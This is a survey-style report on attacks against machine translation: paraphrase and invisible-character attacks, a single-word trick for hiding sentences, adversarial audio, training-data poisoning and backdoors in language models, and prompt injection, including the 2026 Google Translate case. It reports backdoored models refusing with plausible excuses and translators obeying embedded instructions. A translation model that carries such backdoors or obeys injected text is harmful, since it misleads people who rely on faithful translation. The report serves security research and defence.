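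Merkhofer, Henderson and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Translation Using Paraphrase*, also found that attacks seldom carry over between systems trained independently. The team, from MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, replaced words and phrases in English news with close paraphrases and tested eight downloadable systems that translate into German, Czech or Chinese. They aimed to make the translations worse in general rather than to cause a chosen error, and they counted an attack as successful only if it harmed the translations more than it changed the meaning of the source.

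Every attack worked on the system it was designed for. Altered sentences made for each of the eight systems were also tried on the other seven, and only two of these 56 pairings met the standard when the attacker had no human translations to guide the choice of paraphrase. Attacks designed against seven systems at once succeeded against the eighth in four of eight cases. Success was judged on the average over a whole test set, so individual sentences sometimes transferred even when the set failed. The results still suggest that an attacker who can't query or copy a system will have trouble predicting its mistakes.

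Wallace and colleagues proposed a defence against copying a translation service. The service generates 100 alternative translations for each request and discards those that differ too much from its usual one. It then returns the remaining translation that would push a copy's training furthest in the wrong direction. In one setting, this lowered the service's quality from 34.6 to 33.8 BLEU and the copy's from 34.5 to 32.7. The strictest version reduced the share of attacks developed on the copy that also worked on the service from 38% to 27%.

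This gain is modest, and to get it a service would have to do far more computing and give its customers slightly worse translations. Even a perfect version could not stop every attack from transferring, since the researchers found that 11.5% of attacks transferred between two models trained on separate halves of the same data.

### Text that looks normal on the screen

Anyone who reads the source text may notice misspellings and strange strings, but some changes are invisible. A computer stores text as numeric codes, and a font turns the codes into shapes. The translation system receives the codes, but the reader sees only the shapes. Unicode, the standard that assigns the codes, covers more than 140,000 characters, including some that look alike and some that have no visible shape.

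In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) gave Google Translate the word "paypal" with a Cyrillic letter in place of the identical-looking Latin "a". It translated the word into Russian as *папа* ("father") instead of "PayPal", because the mixture of two alphabets was unfamiliar to the system.

An invisible character inside a word has a similar effect because it can split the word into pieces that the system does not recognise as belonging together. Pajola and Conti explored this in *Fall of Giants* (2021), after scammers used such characters to get malicious links past Microsoft's email filters. In *Invisible Threats* (2023), Conti, Farronato and colleagues recount that in the earlier study Google Translate rendered "I wanna kill you" in Italian as *Ti voglio bene*, an expression of affection.

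Other codes control the direction of writing, for example when an Arabic newspaper quotes an English phrase. They can also make characters appear on the screen in a different order from the one in the file. In an example from Boucher and colleagues, the reader sees an instruction to send money to account 1234, but the file contains 4321, and so does the French translation. The system translated the stored text faithfully, so a better translation model would produce the same wrong account number.

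A fourth method hides extra text with codes that delete what comes before them. It is less practical because copying and pasting the passage usually removes the hidden text, so the attacker would have to send the stored text directly to the system.

These methods work without the system's gradients or a copy of the system. Boucher and colleagues used a program that tries many variations of a sentence and keeps those whose translations change the most, so it needs only the system's output. It took about seven minutes per sentence on average. They tested 500 sentences on an English-to-French model from Facebook and 20 each on Google's and Microsoft's services. Translation quality fell further with each added change, up to the maximum of five. Sentences prepared for one commercial service also worsened the other's translations.

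However, those measurements cover general damage to the translation. The researchers also tested whether they could force a chosen result, but only on other tasks, such as recognising the emotion in a sentence. The evidence that hidden characters can cause targeted mistranslation is limited to a few striking examples. Software can also remove or replace many of these characters before translation.

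Text-recognition software, which turns scanned pages into text that a program can translate, can be poisoned to add invisible characters that are not in the original document. Conti and colleagues trained 60 versions of one such program, most of them on data containing images with a small coloured or grey mark on or beside the letter "a". A successfully poisoned program read the letters correctly but added an invisible character wherever the mark appeared.

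Conti and colleagues report a success rate of about 90% when more than 60% of the training images were poisoned. This score averages how often the program responds to the mark and how accurately it reads the visible letters. A program that never responded to the mark would still score nearly 50%, and a score of 90% means that the program responded to at least 80% of the marks. The attacker would need to supply the recognition software or much of its training data. The researchers did not run the resulting text through a translator and relied on the 2021 findings for that step.

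### One word that hides the next sentence

The string that made Bing omit text in 2020 was easy to spot in the English source. In *NMT-Obfuscator Attack*, Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) looked for a single ordinary word that would have the same effect.

The attacker starts with a harmless sentence and a second sentence to hide, then searches for a word to put between them that makes the system translate the whole text almost the same way as the first sentence alone. At each step, the method uses the gradient to find 20 candidate words, then picks the one that a language model scores as most natural in that position.

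In one example, a news sentence about the website of the NSA, a US intelligence agency, was followed by "Although the password is 1234, do not share it with anyone." The attack had added the word "Although". The French translation contained the news sentence but nothing about a password.

The researchers tried to hide five different sentences in translations by two Marian models and by mBART50, a multilingual model. The table shows how often they succeeded.

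| Hidden sentence | Marian, English to French | Marian, English to German | mBART50, English to French |
|---|---|---|---|
| "it's all fake" | 92% | 70% | 78% |
| "I planted the bomb" | 94% | 71% | 78% |
| "the revolution will begin at 6pm" | 81% | 50% | 76% |
| "the secret code is HX532" | 53% | 45% | 64% |
| "the password is 1234, please do not share it with anyone" | 58% | 14% | 58% |
| Average | 76% | 50% | 71% |

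Longer sentences were generally harder to hide. A separate test, in which the researchers lengthened one sentence step by step, confirmed this.

The figures for the shortest sentences may be a little too high. An attack counted as successful if the translation differed from the original by no more than five words or word fragments, and the whole French translation of "it's all fake" can be shorter than that. But the new translations were nearly identical to the originals on average, so the system probably omitted the sentence in most of these cases.

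A text with one added word is less suspicious than one with a string of nonsense. The new texts were about twice as predictable to the language model as those from an adapted version of the 2020 attack, which succeeded about equally often. The researchers did not ask people whether the texts seemed natural. A sudden remark about a bomb after an unrelated news item would surprise any reader of the original, whatever word joins the two. The attack therefore suits cases where readers of the original already know about the message and everyone else sees only the translation.

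The method requires full access to the model, and the attacker has to find a new word for each pair of sentences. Sadrizadeh and colleagues published one example that worked on DeepL, a commercial translator, with "this" as the joining word, but a single example doesn't show how often that would happen. A service that splits text into sentences might also resist the attack better, because it would translate the second sentence separately.

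### Altered speech and music

These experiments on text all date from 2018 to 2024 and used research systems, downloadable models and the commercial translators of the time, so their success rates may not apply to the translators of 2025 and 2026. The most recent evidence concerns speech. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) attacked Nvidia's Canary model and four versions of Meta's Seamless speech translation models, both of which were available before 2025.

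Sound gives an attacker more freedom than text because a recording consists of thousands of numbers per second, and the attacker can adjust each one slightly, which isn't possible with letters. Liu and colleagues used gradients to calculate a faint noise that, when added to a recording, makes the model translate it as a chosen phrase. They kept the noise between 1 and 4 kilohertz to avoid very high and very low sounds.

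They chose five hostile phrases, including "Are you insane?" and "Shame on you." They added noise to 12 recordings of people speaking six languages, which gave 60 combinations of recording and phrase. The table shows results for the large Seamless model translating into English. The last column is a standard estimate of the altered recording's sound quality, from about 1 (bad) to 4.5 (excellent).

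| Strength of the noise | Successful attacks | Sound quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59 of 60 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 52 of 60 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 32 of 60 | 2.4 |

An attack counted as successful if the translation was close enough in meaning to the chosen phrase. The researchers set the threshold by asking ChatGPT for several paraphrases of each phrase and scoring how similar they were to the original. For example, "Have you no shame?" would count for "Shame on you". This standard is reasonable for an insult, but it would be much too loose for a name, which has to be exactly right.

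The quality scores hardly support Liu and colleagues' claim that the noise is imperceptible. At the default strength of 0.1, the recordings scored near the bottom of the scale. Twenty listeners also rated the recordings, and the researchers conclude that most of the noise at this strength did not seriously affect how people perceived the words. A listener would probably understand the speaker but think the recording was poor. At the lowest strength the sound was better, but the attack worked only about half the time.

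One altered recording can mislead audiences in several languages. Noise calculated to produce an English phrase also produced its equivalent in other languages in 14 to 30 of 60 cases, depending on the language. Noise calculated for English, Mandarin, German and French together also worked for two languages left out of the calculation, in 53 of 60 cases for Italian and 55 of 60 for Spanish.

The second attack needs no recording of a speaker. The researchers noticed that the models translate pure music into sentences, so they adjusted a music generator until its output made the model produce the chosen phrase. This worked for nine of ten phrases for English and for six to ten of them for each of the other five languages. The music doesn't have to be quiet, because listeners have no reason to suspect it, and an attacker can reuse the same piece.

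In the third test, the researchers played the music through a loudspeaker and recorded it with a microphone or a mobile phone. They had designed these pieces to withstand echoes, background noise and speech. The model produced the chosen phrase in 667 of 1,200 attempts, or 56%, with similar results for Seamless and Canary. A conference hall would be much harder, because the test room was small and the microphone was only 50 centimetres from the loudspeaker. The researchers also used just six pieces of music for each attack.

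The attacks were also fairly fragile. Converting the altered speech recordings to a coarser digital format cut successes from 52 of 60 to 12, although it did not fully restore the original meaning.

All of the attacks on speech aimed to replace an entire utterance with a short, common phrase. Liu and colleagues did not try to change one name and leave the rest of the translation intact, though that would be more useful to an attacker who wants the error to go unnoticed. They also assumed that the attacker has the model's parameters, which is realistic for Seamless and Canary because anyone can download those models. An organisation that runs such a model on its own computers to keep its recordings private may be using the same model an attacker has practised on.

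## What changes when the translator is a large language model?

Most of the systems in these experiments could only translate. Developers increasingly use large language models instead, which also answer questions, summarise documents and follow instructions. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) compares Gemma 3, a downloadable language model from Google, with NLLB, Meta's dedicated translator. With no special instructions, the version of Gemma with 12 billion parameters was about as good as NLLB, and the one with 27 billion was better in every language tested. The gap widened when Gemma was given instructions about the audience and purpose of the translation, which NLLB cannot accept.

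A language model gives an attacker more places to intervene. It first learns from an enormous amount of general web text, most of it without translations. Instruction tuning then trains it further on sample requests and good responses. Companies often buy these samples from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could infiltrate those contractors. Many developers also publish the model's trained parameters, or weights, which anyone can download, train further and republish.

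There is also no firm separation between the text to translate and the instructions to follow. A dedicated translator receives a source text x, and treats everything in x as something to translate. A language model receives the developer's instruction i and the text x joined into one sequence, and calculates the probability of a translation y from both:

P(y | i, x; θ)

Developers usually put markers between the instruction i and the text x, but the markers are part of the same sequence. Only training examples have taught the model to obey i and translate x. If x also contains an instruction, nothing in the formula gives i priority over it.

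### Two hundred and fifty documents

The best evidence on poisoning models trained on general web text comes from Souly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In 2025 they trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each one on about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model's training text was over 20 times as long as the smallest's.

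The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger string, then several hundred random tokens. For the two smaller model sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They trained three models for every combination, 72 in all.

To test the models, they added the trigger to 300 prompts and measured how much less predictable the continuations became. An increase of 50 on their scale meant noticeably damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is a very different share of the smallest and largest training sets:

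420,000 / 12 billion ≈ 0.0035%

420,000 / 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

If attackers needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, the largest model would have required more than 5,000 poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the extra clean text. Planting 250 documents still takes some work, because most attempts to get text into a training set fail.

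The trigger made the models produce gibberish, so the experiment does not by itself show targeted mistranslation. Any reader would notice gibberish, which is a much cruder result than one wrong name in a good sentence. The task was also easier because the trigger was an arbitrary string, which presumably has few or no correct uses in the clean text to compete with the poison. A well-known name has many correct uses, and more of them in a larger training set, so the number of poisoned documents needed to corrupt it might grow with the training set after all. The researchers leave open whether more complex behaviour requires more poison.

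They did test one behaviour that is slightly closer to translation. They resumed training Pythia, an openly documented model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Although the share of poisoned examples in the data varied from 0.1% to 5%, success again depended on how many of them the model had seen. The model kept writing in English when the input contained a string that only resembled the trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

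The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. When the researchers taught a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the amount of poisoned data needed. They did not test whether a backdoor planted during general web training would survive the instruction and safety training that commercial models later go through.

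### Names and topics as triggers

Other researchers have used real names as triggers, mostly by poisoning the later stages of training. *TuBA* fine-tuned GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, on data that included poisoned French examples. In nearly every test, the model then refused reasonable requests that mentioned Obama and gave a plausible excuse. This also happened in languages with other scripts, although only the French data contained poison. A name can therefore activate a backdoor in a commercial model, but the main GPT-4o tests poisoned 20% of the fine-tuning examples, a share that an outsider could not reach by contributing a few web pages.

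Someone who publishes a modified model can use as much poisoned training data as they like. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) consider a builder who plants a political or commercial bias and then shares the weights on a platform such as Hugging Face. In over 1,000 evaluations, they compared triggers based on particular words with triggers based on a subject, such as a politician or company. Both could make a model biased while largely preserving its score on a standard knowledge test. Subject triggers were generally better at producing hostile responses, and neither kind was good at producing favourable ones. The methods they tried for removing the backdoors worked, but either made the model considerably worse or required a lot of computing.

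These models were answering questions rather than translating. In *OPBACKDOOR* (September 2026), Xue, Zhang and colleagues trained translation assistants to favour or disfavour particular named products.

### Does a backdoor in one language work in others?

Poison can also spread between languages in a language model, as it did in the multilingual translation system. *TuBA* contains the strongest evidence. The researchers fine-tuned BLOOM, an open multilingual model, on 5,000 instruction examples in each of 12 languages. Poisoning a fifth of the Portuguese and Vietnamese examples made the model produce a hateful sentence in 71% of tests, averaged over all 12 languages. The backdoors spread least to languages such as German, Korean and Thai, which were missing from BLOOM's general training. With GPT-4o, poison in French or Chinese alone caused refusals in over 99% of tests on average. The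 researchers conclude that a model that connects languages better also spreads backdoors better.

But the results vary greatly from model to model. Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025), in *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!*, poisoned 3.3% of the data for three models that rate how toxic a sentence is. They poisoned one of six languages at a time and tested the trigger in all six. Their published averages include the poisoned language, which makes the attack seem to spread to other languages more than it did. The last column of this table leaves that language out.

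| Model | Published average success | Average in the other five languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 71.6% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.4% | 10.9% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 13.5% | 1.2% |

The backdoor hardly spread in Aya, a model designed for multilingual use. In Gemma, poison in English affected Hindi sentences 93% of the time, but poison in Hindi affected no other language more than 2% of the time. Beniwal and colleagues left translation to future work. If translation behaves the same way, an attacker could not count on changing English output by poisoning a poorly checked language.

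An attacker can also use the input language as the trigger. *BadLingual* (2025) describes a backdoor that affects only people who write in a chosen language. In the version summarised in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, people who write in German get biased or wrong responses, while everyone else gets normal ones. Testing such a model only in English and French would not reveal the backdoor.

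### Asking a translator not to translate

Prompt injection requires no access to the training data or the weights. Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, tested it by asking models to translate 817 general-knowledge questions between English and German, French, Romanian or Russian. In the attacked version, the text began with an instruction to answer the question instead of translating it.

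BLEU was a poor measure of failure. In one example, a good translation of a question about banned films scored 23, while a sentence that answered the question instead of translating it scored 39. The researchers therefore counted how many outputs ended with a question mark. This is a rough test, and one model passed it by repeating the question in English.

Larger models were sometimes easier to divert. When OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT models translated from English into German or French, the mid-sized models resisted best and the largest did much worse. Two later GPT-3.5 models of the same size as the largest reversed that trend. Showing Meta's Llama 2 a single sample translation first also reversed it.

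The language of the source text also seemed to matter. Under attack, 63% of translations from German into English ended with a question mark, compared with 49% from English into German. Sun and Miceli-Barone suggest that a question is more distracting in the language a model knows best. However, two of the six model families translated only from English, so the two averages cover slightly different sets of models.

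In *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024) extended their earlier test to systems in the field's main annual competition. They used the direct instruction and four more elaborate attacks, and had a language model judge whether each output was a translation, an answer or something else. The table gives the share judged to be answers. In the "task switch" attack, the text imitates a finished translation, then asks for an answer.

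| Type of system | No attack | Direct instruction | Task switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose language models | 6% | 46% | 39% |
| Language models fine-tuned for translation | 6% | 26% | 31% |
| Commercial online translators | 7% | 14% | 32% |
| Other competition entries | 6% | 22% | 30% |

With the direct instruction, general-purpose models answered far more often than models fine-tuned for translation, which suggests that specialised training helps. The task-switch figures are less informative because the last row includes dedicated systems that were never trained to follow instructions, and they too appear to have answered 30% of the time. Some of those outputs were probably garbled translations that the judge misread. Two further attacks, written in a data format called JSON, mostly confused the systems instead of making them answer.

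This larger test did not confirm that English is always the more dangerous language. Miceli-Barone and Sun wrote the attacks both in English and in the expected source language for systems that translate from Czech into Ukrainian or from Japanese into Chinese. When the direct instruction was in English rather than in the source language, general-purpose models answered 23 percentage points less often, but commercial translators answered 17 points more often and models fine-tuned for translation 16 points more often.

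*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes tests of hidden instructions meant to make Google's Gemini 2.0 leak a passport number. Translating the instructions from English into German, Spanish, French or Chinese weakened 74% of them, including most of the effective ones. But some that had worked poorly in English became stronger, especially in Chinese, so an analyst can't assume that an injection is harmless because it is in an unusual language.

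### Are newer models more resistant?

The 2024 tests used models that are now old. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, tested six newer downloadable models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on four tasks that included translation from English into Chinese. The injected text was an instruction to output a fixed phrase and nothing else. The researchers also tested six levels of protection in the developer's prompt, from one that only stated the task to one that marked where the input text began and ended, repeated the task after it, and included a warning to ignore any instructions inside it.

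They scored each combination of model and prompt from 0 to 1:

robustness = 1 − average predicted probability that an injection succeeds

The predictions are scores from a program that examines the model's internal calculations. They were reliable, since ranking by score almost exactly matched ranking by actual success rate.

Translation was the least robust of the four tasks. It scored 0.265 with the simplest prompt, so about 73% of injections should succeed, and 0.487 with the most protective one, so about 51% should. Answering questions about a passage scored 0.622 and 0.831 respectively. Qin and colleagues suggest that a model asked to reproduce a text faithfully is more likely to act on an instruction inside it.

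Their results also help explain the puzzling effect of size in the 2024 tests. These are the robustness scores for three sizes of Qwen3, a Chinese model family, averaged over all four tasks.

| Parameters | Simplest prompt | Most protective prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.420 | 0.516 |
| 8 billion | 0.355 | 0.814 |
| 32 billion | 0.206 | 0.837 |

A larger model is better at following both the developer's instructions and the attacker's, which helps the attacker when the developer's prompt is bare but mostly helps the developer when the prompt is careful. The tests did not include the largest commercial models of 2026, which may do better.

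Qin and colleagues were mainly trying to improve detection. Their program measures how much of the model's attention, the weight it gives to each earlier part of the sequence, goes to the developer's instruction rather than to the text:

ρ = attention to instruction / (attention to instruction + attention to text)

Using many such ratios, the program detected almost perfectly whether an injection was present. It was less accurate at predicting which injections would succeed, and least accurate in translation, where it caught 92% of the successful injections but would also have blocked 31% of those that would have failed. In a test on a different task, attackers who could see the program's scores got 24% of their injections through. The program needs access to the model's internals, so a customer of a closed translation service can't use it.

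### The Google Translate case

The problem appeared publicly in Google Translate in February 2026. Google had switched the service to its Gemini models in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words*. A Tumblr user then discovered that typing a question in a language such as Chinese, with an English request below it to answer it, could produce an answer instead of a translation. Someone known online as Pliny the Liberator used the same trick to get instructions for making drugs and malware.

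On 7 February, another user repeated nearly all of the original examples in a desktop browser. The service gave the capital of France and the sum of two and two, but refused to give an opinion about Google's founders. In about half of the attempts, it answered that it was conscious. It also identified itself as a large language model trained by Google. The exact model isn't publicly known, and The Decoder warns that the service's claim to be a particular version of Gemini is not reliable evidence.

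Several other people could not reproduce the behaviour on their phones, and at least one person who tried on 10 February got only ordinary output on every setting. Another could still reproduce it on a desktop computer, but got a different response when the browser identified itself as a phone. Google may have been running different translation systems for different users or devices, which would explain the failures even if it had not fixed the behaviour.

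Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) reported on 9 February that the problem occurred only in the new Advanced mode and only in certain languages. Users could avoid it by switching back to Classic mode. Google had not commented publicly by then.

In all of these examples, the people who typed the instructions also read the output, so nobody was deceived. But the examples show that text inside a document could control part of what a major translation service produced, so a stranger who wrote the document could have controlled it too.

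### A visible answer or a changed name

Readers usually notice when a model answers a question instead of translating it. They get no such warning when a translation is correct except for one name, and the injection studies did not measure how often an attacker can cause this. If a model changed only the person named in a question, the output would still end with a question mark, and Sun and Miceli-Barone's test would count it as a successful translation. Qin and colleagues' injections replaced the whole output with a fixed phrase. The 46% and 73% figures are therefore not success rates for targeted mistranslation.

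Changing a name might be easier than stopping the translation, because the model can follow the injected instruction and still translate the text. Language models are useful to translators partly because they accept requests about wording, and a request to write a name a certain way resembles a normal glossary entry. But a model that translates everything faithfully would also translate the injected instruction, revealing it to the reader. No published experiment seems to have tested which happens more often.

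## Has targeted mistranslation been seen outside the laboratory?

Public translation services have repeatedly mistranslated politically sensitive names and phrases in ways that looked deliberate, but nobody has publicly shown that an outsider planted any of these errors. There also seems to be no confirmed public case of anyone poisoning a translator used by an intelligence agency, although an agency that discovered such an attack would have good reason to keep it secret.

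### "Mordor" and the sad little horse

In early January 2016, Google Translate translated the Ukrainian for "Russian Federation" into Russian as "Mordor", the evil realm in *The Lord of the Rings*. It also translated the surname of Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, as "sad little horse". According to RFE/RL's *Google Translate Makes Russia 'Mordor,' Lavrov 'Sad Little Horse'*, the errors lasted for at least most of a day. Ukrainian media also reported that it translated "Russians" as "occupiers", but a test on 5 January did not reproduce this.

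Google's press office called the insulting translations a mistake by an automatic system that relies on patterns in hundreds of millions of documents, according to Meduza's *Spokesperson explains why Google Translate thought Russia is Tolkien's land of evil* (2016). The Independent's *Google says Russian translation error* linked the insults to people protesting against Russia's operations in Ukraine. That leaves open whether protesters submitted the insults to Google or just used them online.

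Earlier errors between the two languages had favoured both sides. In November 2015, "All-Ukrainian" reportedly came out as "All-Russian". Earlier that year, the "Revolution of Dignity", a Ukrainian name for the uprising that overthrew President Yanukovych, became "political crisis in Ukraine". The system could have learned these errors from what both sides were writing, which is a simpler explanation than sabotage by two rival groups.

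### Sentences that came out reversed

In June 2019, during mass protests in Hong Kong, Google Translate translated "I am sad to see Hong Kong become part of China" into Chinese with "happy" in place of "sad". The news agency AFP reproduced the error on the morning of 14 June and got a correct translation an hour later, according to its report in Hong Kong Free Press (2019). It is not clear how long the error had existed. The same error occurred with some other combinations of countries and territories.

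Google told AFP that automatic systems sometimes turn a negative into a positive by mistake. US Senator Josh Hawley wrote to Google's chief executive that the company might have been negligent, and pointed to its financial interest in good relations with Beijing. The letter, which Hawley's office published as *Sen. Hawley Sends Letter to Google CEO Regarding Chinese Translation "Mistake"* (2019), contains no evidence that anyone acted on purpose.

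The linguist Mark Liberman suggested an innocent cause in a comment on Language Log's *Google Translate sabotage* (2019). Translation systems favour word sequences that are common in the target language, whatever the source text says. Bayes' rule shows how this can reverse a sentence:

P(translation | source) ∝ P(source | translation) × P(translation)

The first factor on the right measures how well the source fits the translation, and the second measures how common the translation is as a piece of text. Suppose the English word "sad" is 5 times as likely given the correct translation as given the wrong one, but Chinese writers express happiness about Hong Kong joining China 20 times as often as sadness. The wrong translation then scores 4 times as high as the correct one. These numbers are invented. Neural systems do not calculate the two factors separately, but they can acquire the same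 bias from the text they learn to produce.

A similar complaint followed in August 2020, when "Down with the Communists" came out in Chinese as "Live with the Communist Party". Taiwan News (2020) then tried "Down with the 50-cent Party", in which "50-cent Party" is slang for paid pro-Beijing commenters, and got "Party with 50 cents". A propagandist would have little reason to plant that second error, so the system had probably failed to translate "down with" correctly. The report doesn't include the error's duration or a response from Google.

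In January 2021, "China breaks promise" came out as "China keeps its promise". Language Log's *Google Translate Sabotage, part 2* (2021) argued that somebody must have sabotaged the service, since the sentence is easy and a Chinese competitor, Baidu, translated it correctly. Google soon corrected that exact phrase. One reader then tried variations with different names:

| Wording | China | America | Google |
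|---|---|---|---|
| … breaks promise | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| … breaks promises | Reversed | Reversed | Correct |
| … breaks its promise | Reversed | Reversed | Correct |
| … breaks a promise | Reversed | Correct | Correct |
| … breaks another promise | Correct | Correct | Correct |

Another reader had found that the service also reversed the meaning of "Panda breaks promise" and of the same sentence about Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen. These were informal tests of a service that was changing at the time. Still, somebody who wanted to make China look trustworthy had no reason to reverse sentences about America, Tsai or pandas.

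The panda example also shows why public cases are a biased sample. People share a translation that reverses the meaning of a sentence about China because it looks political, but hardly anyone would complain about the same error in a sentence about a panda. The well-known errors would therefore look like propaganda even if all such errors were accidental.

### A missing name and three related insults

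During Xi Jinping's visit to Myanmar in January 2020, Facebook's Burmese-to-English translator rendered the Chinese president's name as "Mr Shithole". The insult appeared throughout a translated statement on the official page of Aung San Suu Kyi, the country's leader. Facebook apologised and said it had fixed a technical issue, but DispatchLIVE (2020) reported that it was unclear how long the error had lasted.

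Facebook said its Burmese data did not contain Xi's name, so the translation was a guess. According to The Guardian's *Facebook blames 'technical error' for Xi Jinping offensive name translation gaffe*, the company also said that similar Burmese words starting with "xi" and "shi" produced the same insult. This is the most convincing innocent explanation in any of these cases, because it identifies a cause and predicts other errors that outsiders could have checked. It also fits the experiments in which a system's translation of a rare name depended on very little evidence.

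A case from November 2021 is harder to explain. Google Translate turned "AIDS" into "Communist Party of China Central Committee", "AIDS virus" into "CPC virus" (the Communist Party's initials) and "AIDS patient" into "Wuhan resident". A Communist Youth League account posted screenshots at about 7 pm and reported at about 10:30 pm that Google had fixed the problem. These details come from a Global Times article that sunnylin01 (2021) reposted as *Google's inappropriate translation sparks online outrage in China*. Google again blamed patterns in existing translations.

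The three errors share a hostile theme, and they are neither reversals nor guesses based on similar spelling, so they fit planting better than the other public cases do. But many people were writing angrily about the Party, Wuhan and a different virus at the time, and a system could have learned the association from their writing. According to the article, users had also typed the Chinese word for AIDS while the service was set to translate from English. The system had probably seen few correct examples of such input, so a small amount of bad data could have had a large effect. The Global Times later accused popular translation services of cheating users over China, but the errors alone do not prove that.

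The most recent incident, in which Google Translate answered questions instead of translating them in February 2026, involved users who typed the instructions themselves.

### User suggestions and sincere insults

Many people who complained about these errors blamed user suggestions. In 2019 Google let anyone propose a better translation, and a reader of Language Log described a programme in which volunteers also rated other people's translations. An attacker could have submitted the same false correction from many accounts and used other accounts to approve it.

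If an operator trains its system on suggestions, submitting false ones is easier than planting web pages, because a suggestion already pairs a source phrase with its translation and does not have to get past a crawler or mining software. But the operator can record which account made each suggestion and when, which should make a campaign easier to trace. None of the reports on these cases shows that suggestions caused the error, or how much weight Google gave them.

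People can also submit slanted suggestions without meaning to deceive. A Ukrainian who proposed "occupiers" as a translation of "Russians" in 2016 may have thought it was the right word.

Ordinary web text can have the same effect. If one writer reports an event in Ukrainian using Russia's official name, and another reports it in Russian using the insult "Mordor", mining software may pair the two sentences because everything else matches. With enough such pairs, the system would learn to translate the official name as "Mordor", even though neither writer was thinking about machine translation.

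### Governments that publish in bulk

Governments publish a great deal of text to persuade people, and developers collect it as training data. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched the FineWeb collections for pages from state media, including both independent public broadcasters and government-controlled outlets. State media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, and nearly 60% of those pages came from government-controlled outlets. A translation system trained on back-translations of this text would learn the outlets' names for people and places as normal usage.

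State media made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but the share of those pages that came from government-controlled outlets had risen from 39% in 2013 to 93%. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump mainly to publishers blocking web crawlers, which removed far more independent pages than controlled ones. A training set can therefore become more slanted even if no government publishes more. The exact shares are uncertain because the researchers applied 2025 ratings of government control to all years, but 2022 ratings gave a similar rise, from 33% to 82%.

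Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of CulturaX for passages from news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so counting pages on official sites would miss most of the copies.

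The researchers then trained Llama 2 further on 6,400 scripted articles. When asked about Chinese politics in Chinese, it gave a more favourable answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time. Training on other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. Waight and colleagues compare this to data poisoning but believe the influence on commercial models has so far been unintentional. The effect is also on the tone of answers, which is very different from changing one name in a translation.

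The Pravda network is the best-known suspected attempt to influence AI models. It consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people. A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers.

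*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) reports much lower figures. Its researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots in April 2025 and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a site in the network, usually with a warning or alongside conflicting reports. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and for counting answers that identified a claim as disinformation. Nearly all the citations came in answers about obscure claims, so they blame data voids, topics that reliable sources hardly cover.

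The lower figures are persuasive, but the two explanations, deliberate influence and data voids, partly overlap. Poisoning works best where few correct examples compete with it, so a deliberate campaign would also have the most effect on obscure topics. Neither study tested translation. The chatbots could also search the web, so their citations are weak evidence of what they had learned in training.

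Some developers already treat propaganda as contamination. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the Latvian company Tilde that covers 34 European languages. The developers blocked websites known for propaganda but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text. They then filtered out whole topics, including war and geopolitics, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents. This is evidence that propaganda reaches training data, but not that anyone wrote it for that purpose.

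Governments also accuse each other's supporters of poisoning. *Beware of "data poisoning" by Japanese right-wing forces* (2026), published by China Military Online in October, alleged that Japanese groups were feeding falsified accounts of the Second World War to large language models. Its author, Lu Hao of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, cites unnamed media reports and identifies no poisoned dataset or affected model. One of Lu's examples is a Japanese government AI system whose source material starts in 1947. Even if accurate, this example describes an operator choosing its own data rather than an outsider poisoning it.

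### Translators that censor by design

Companies that run translation services can also alter the translations. In 2024 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, studied five services available in China: Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Youdao and Microsoft's Bing. It found 11,634 censorship rules, according to a summary of the study by Lantern, a collection of research findings on censorship. All five services automatically left out content, and only Alibaba displayed any notice. In a sample of 286 rules, the vast majority concerned political subjects such as dissidents, Party leaders and Tiananmen Square, and one concerned erotic content.

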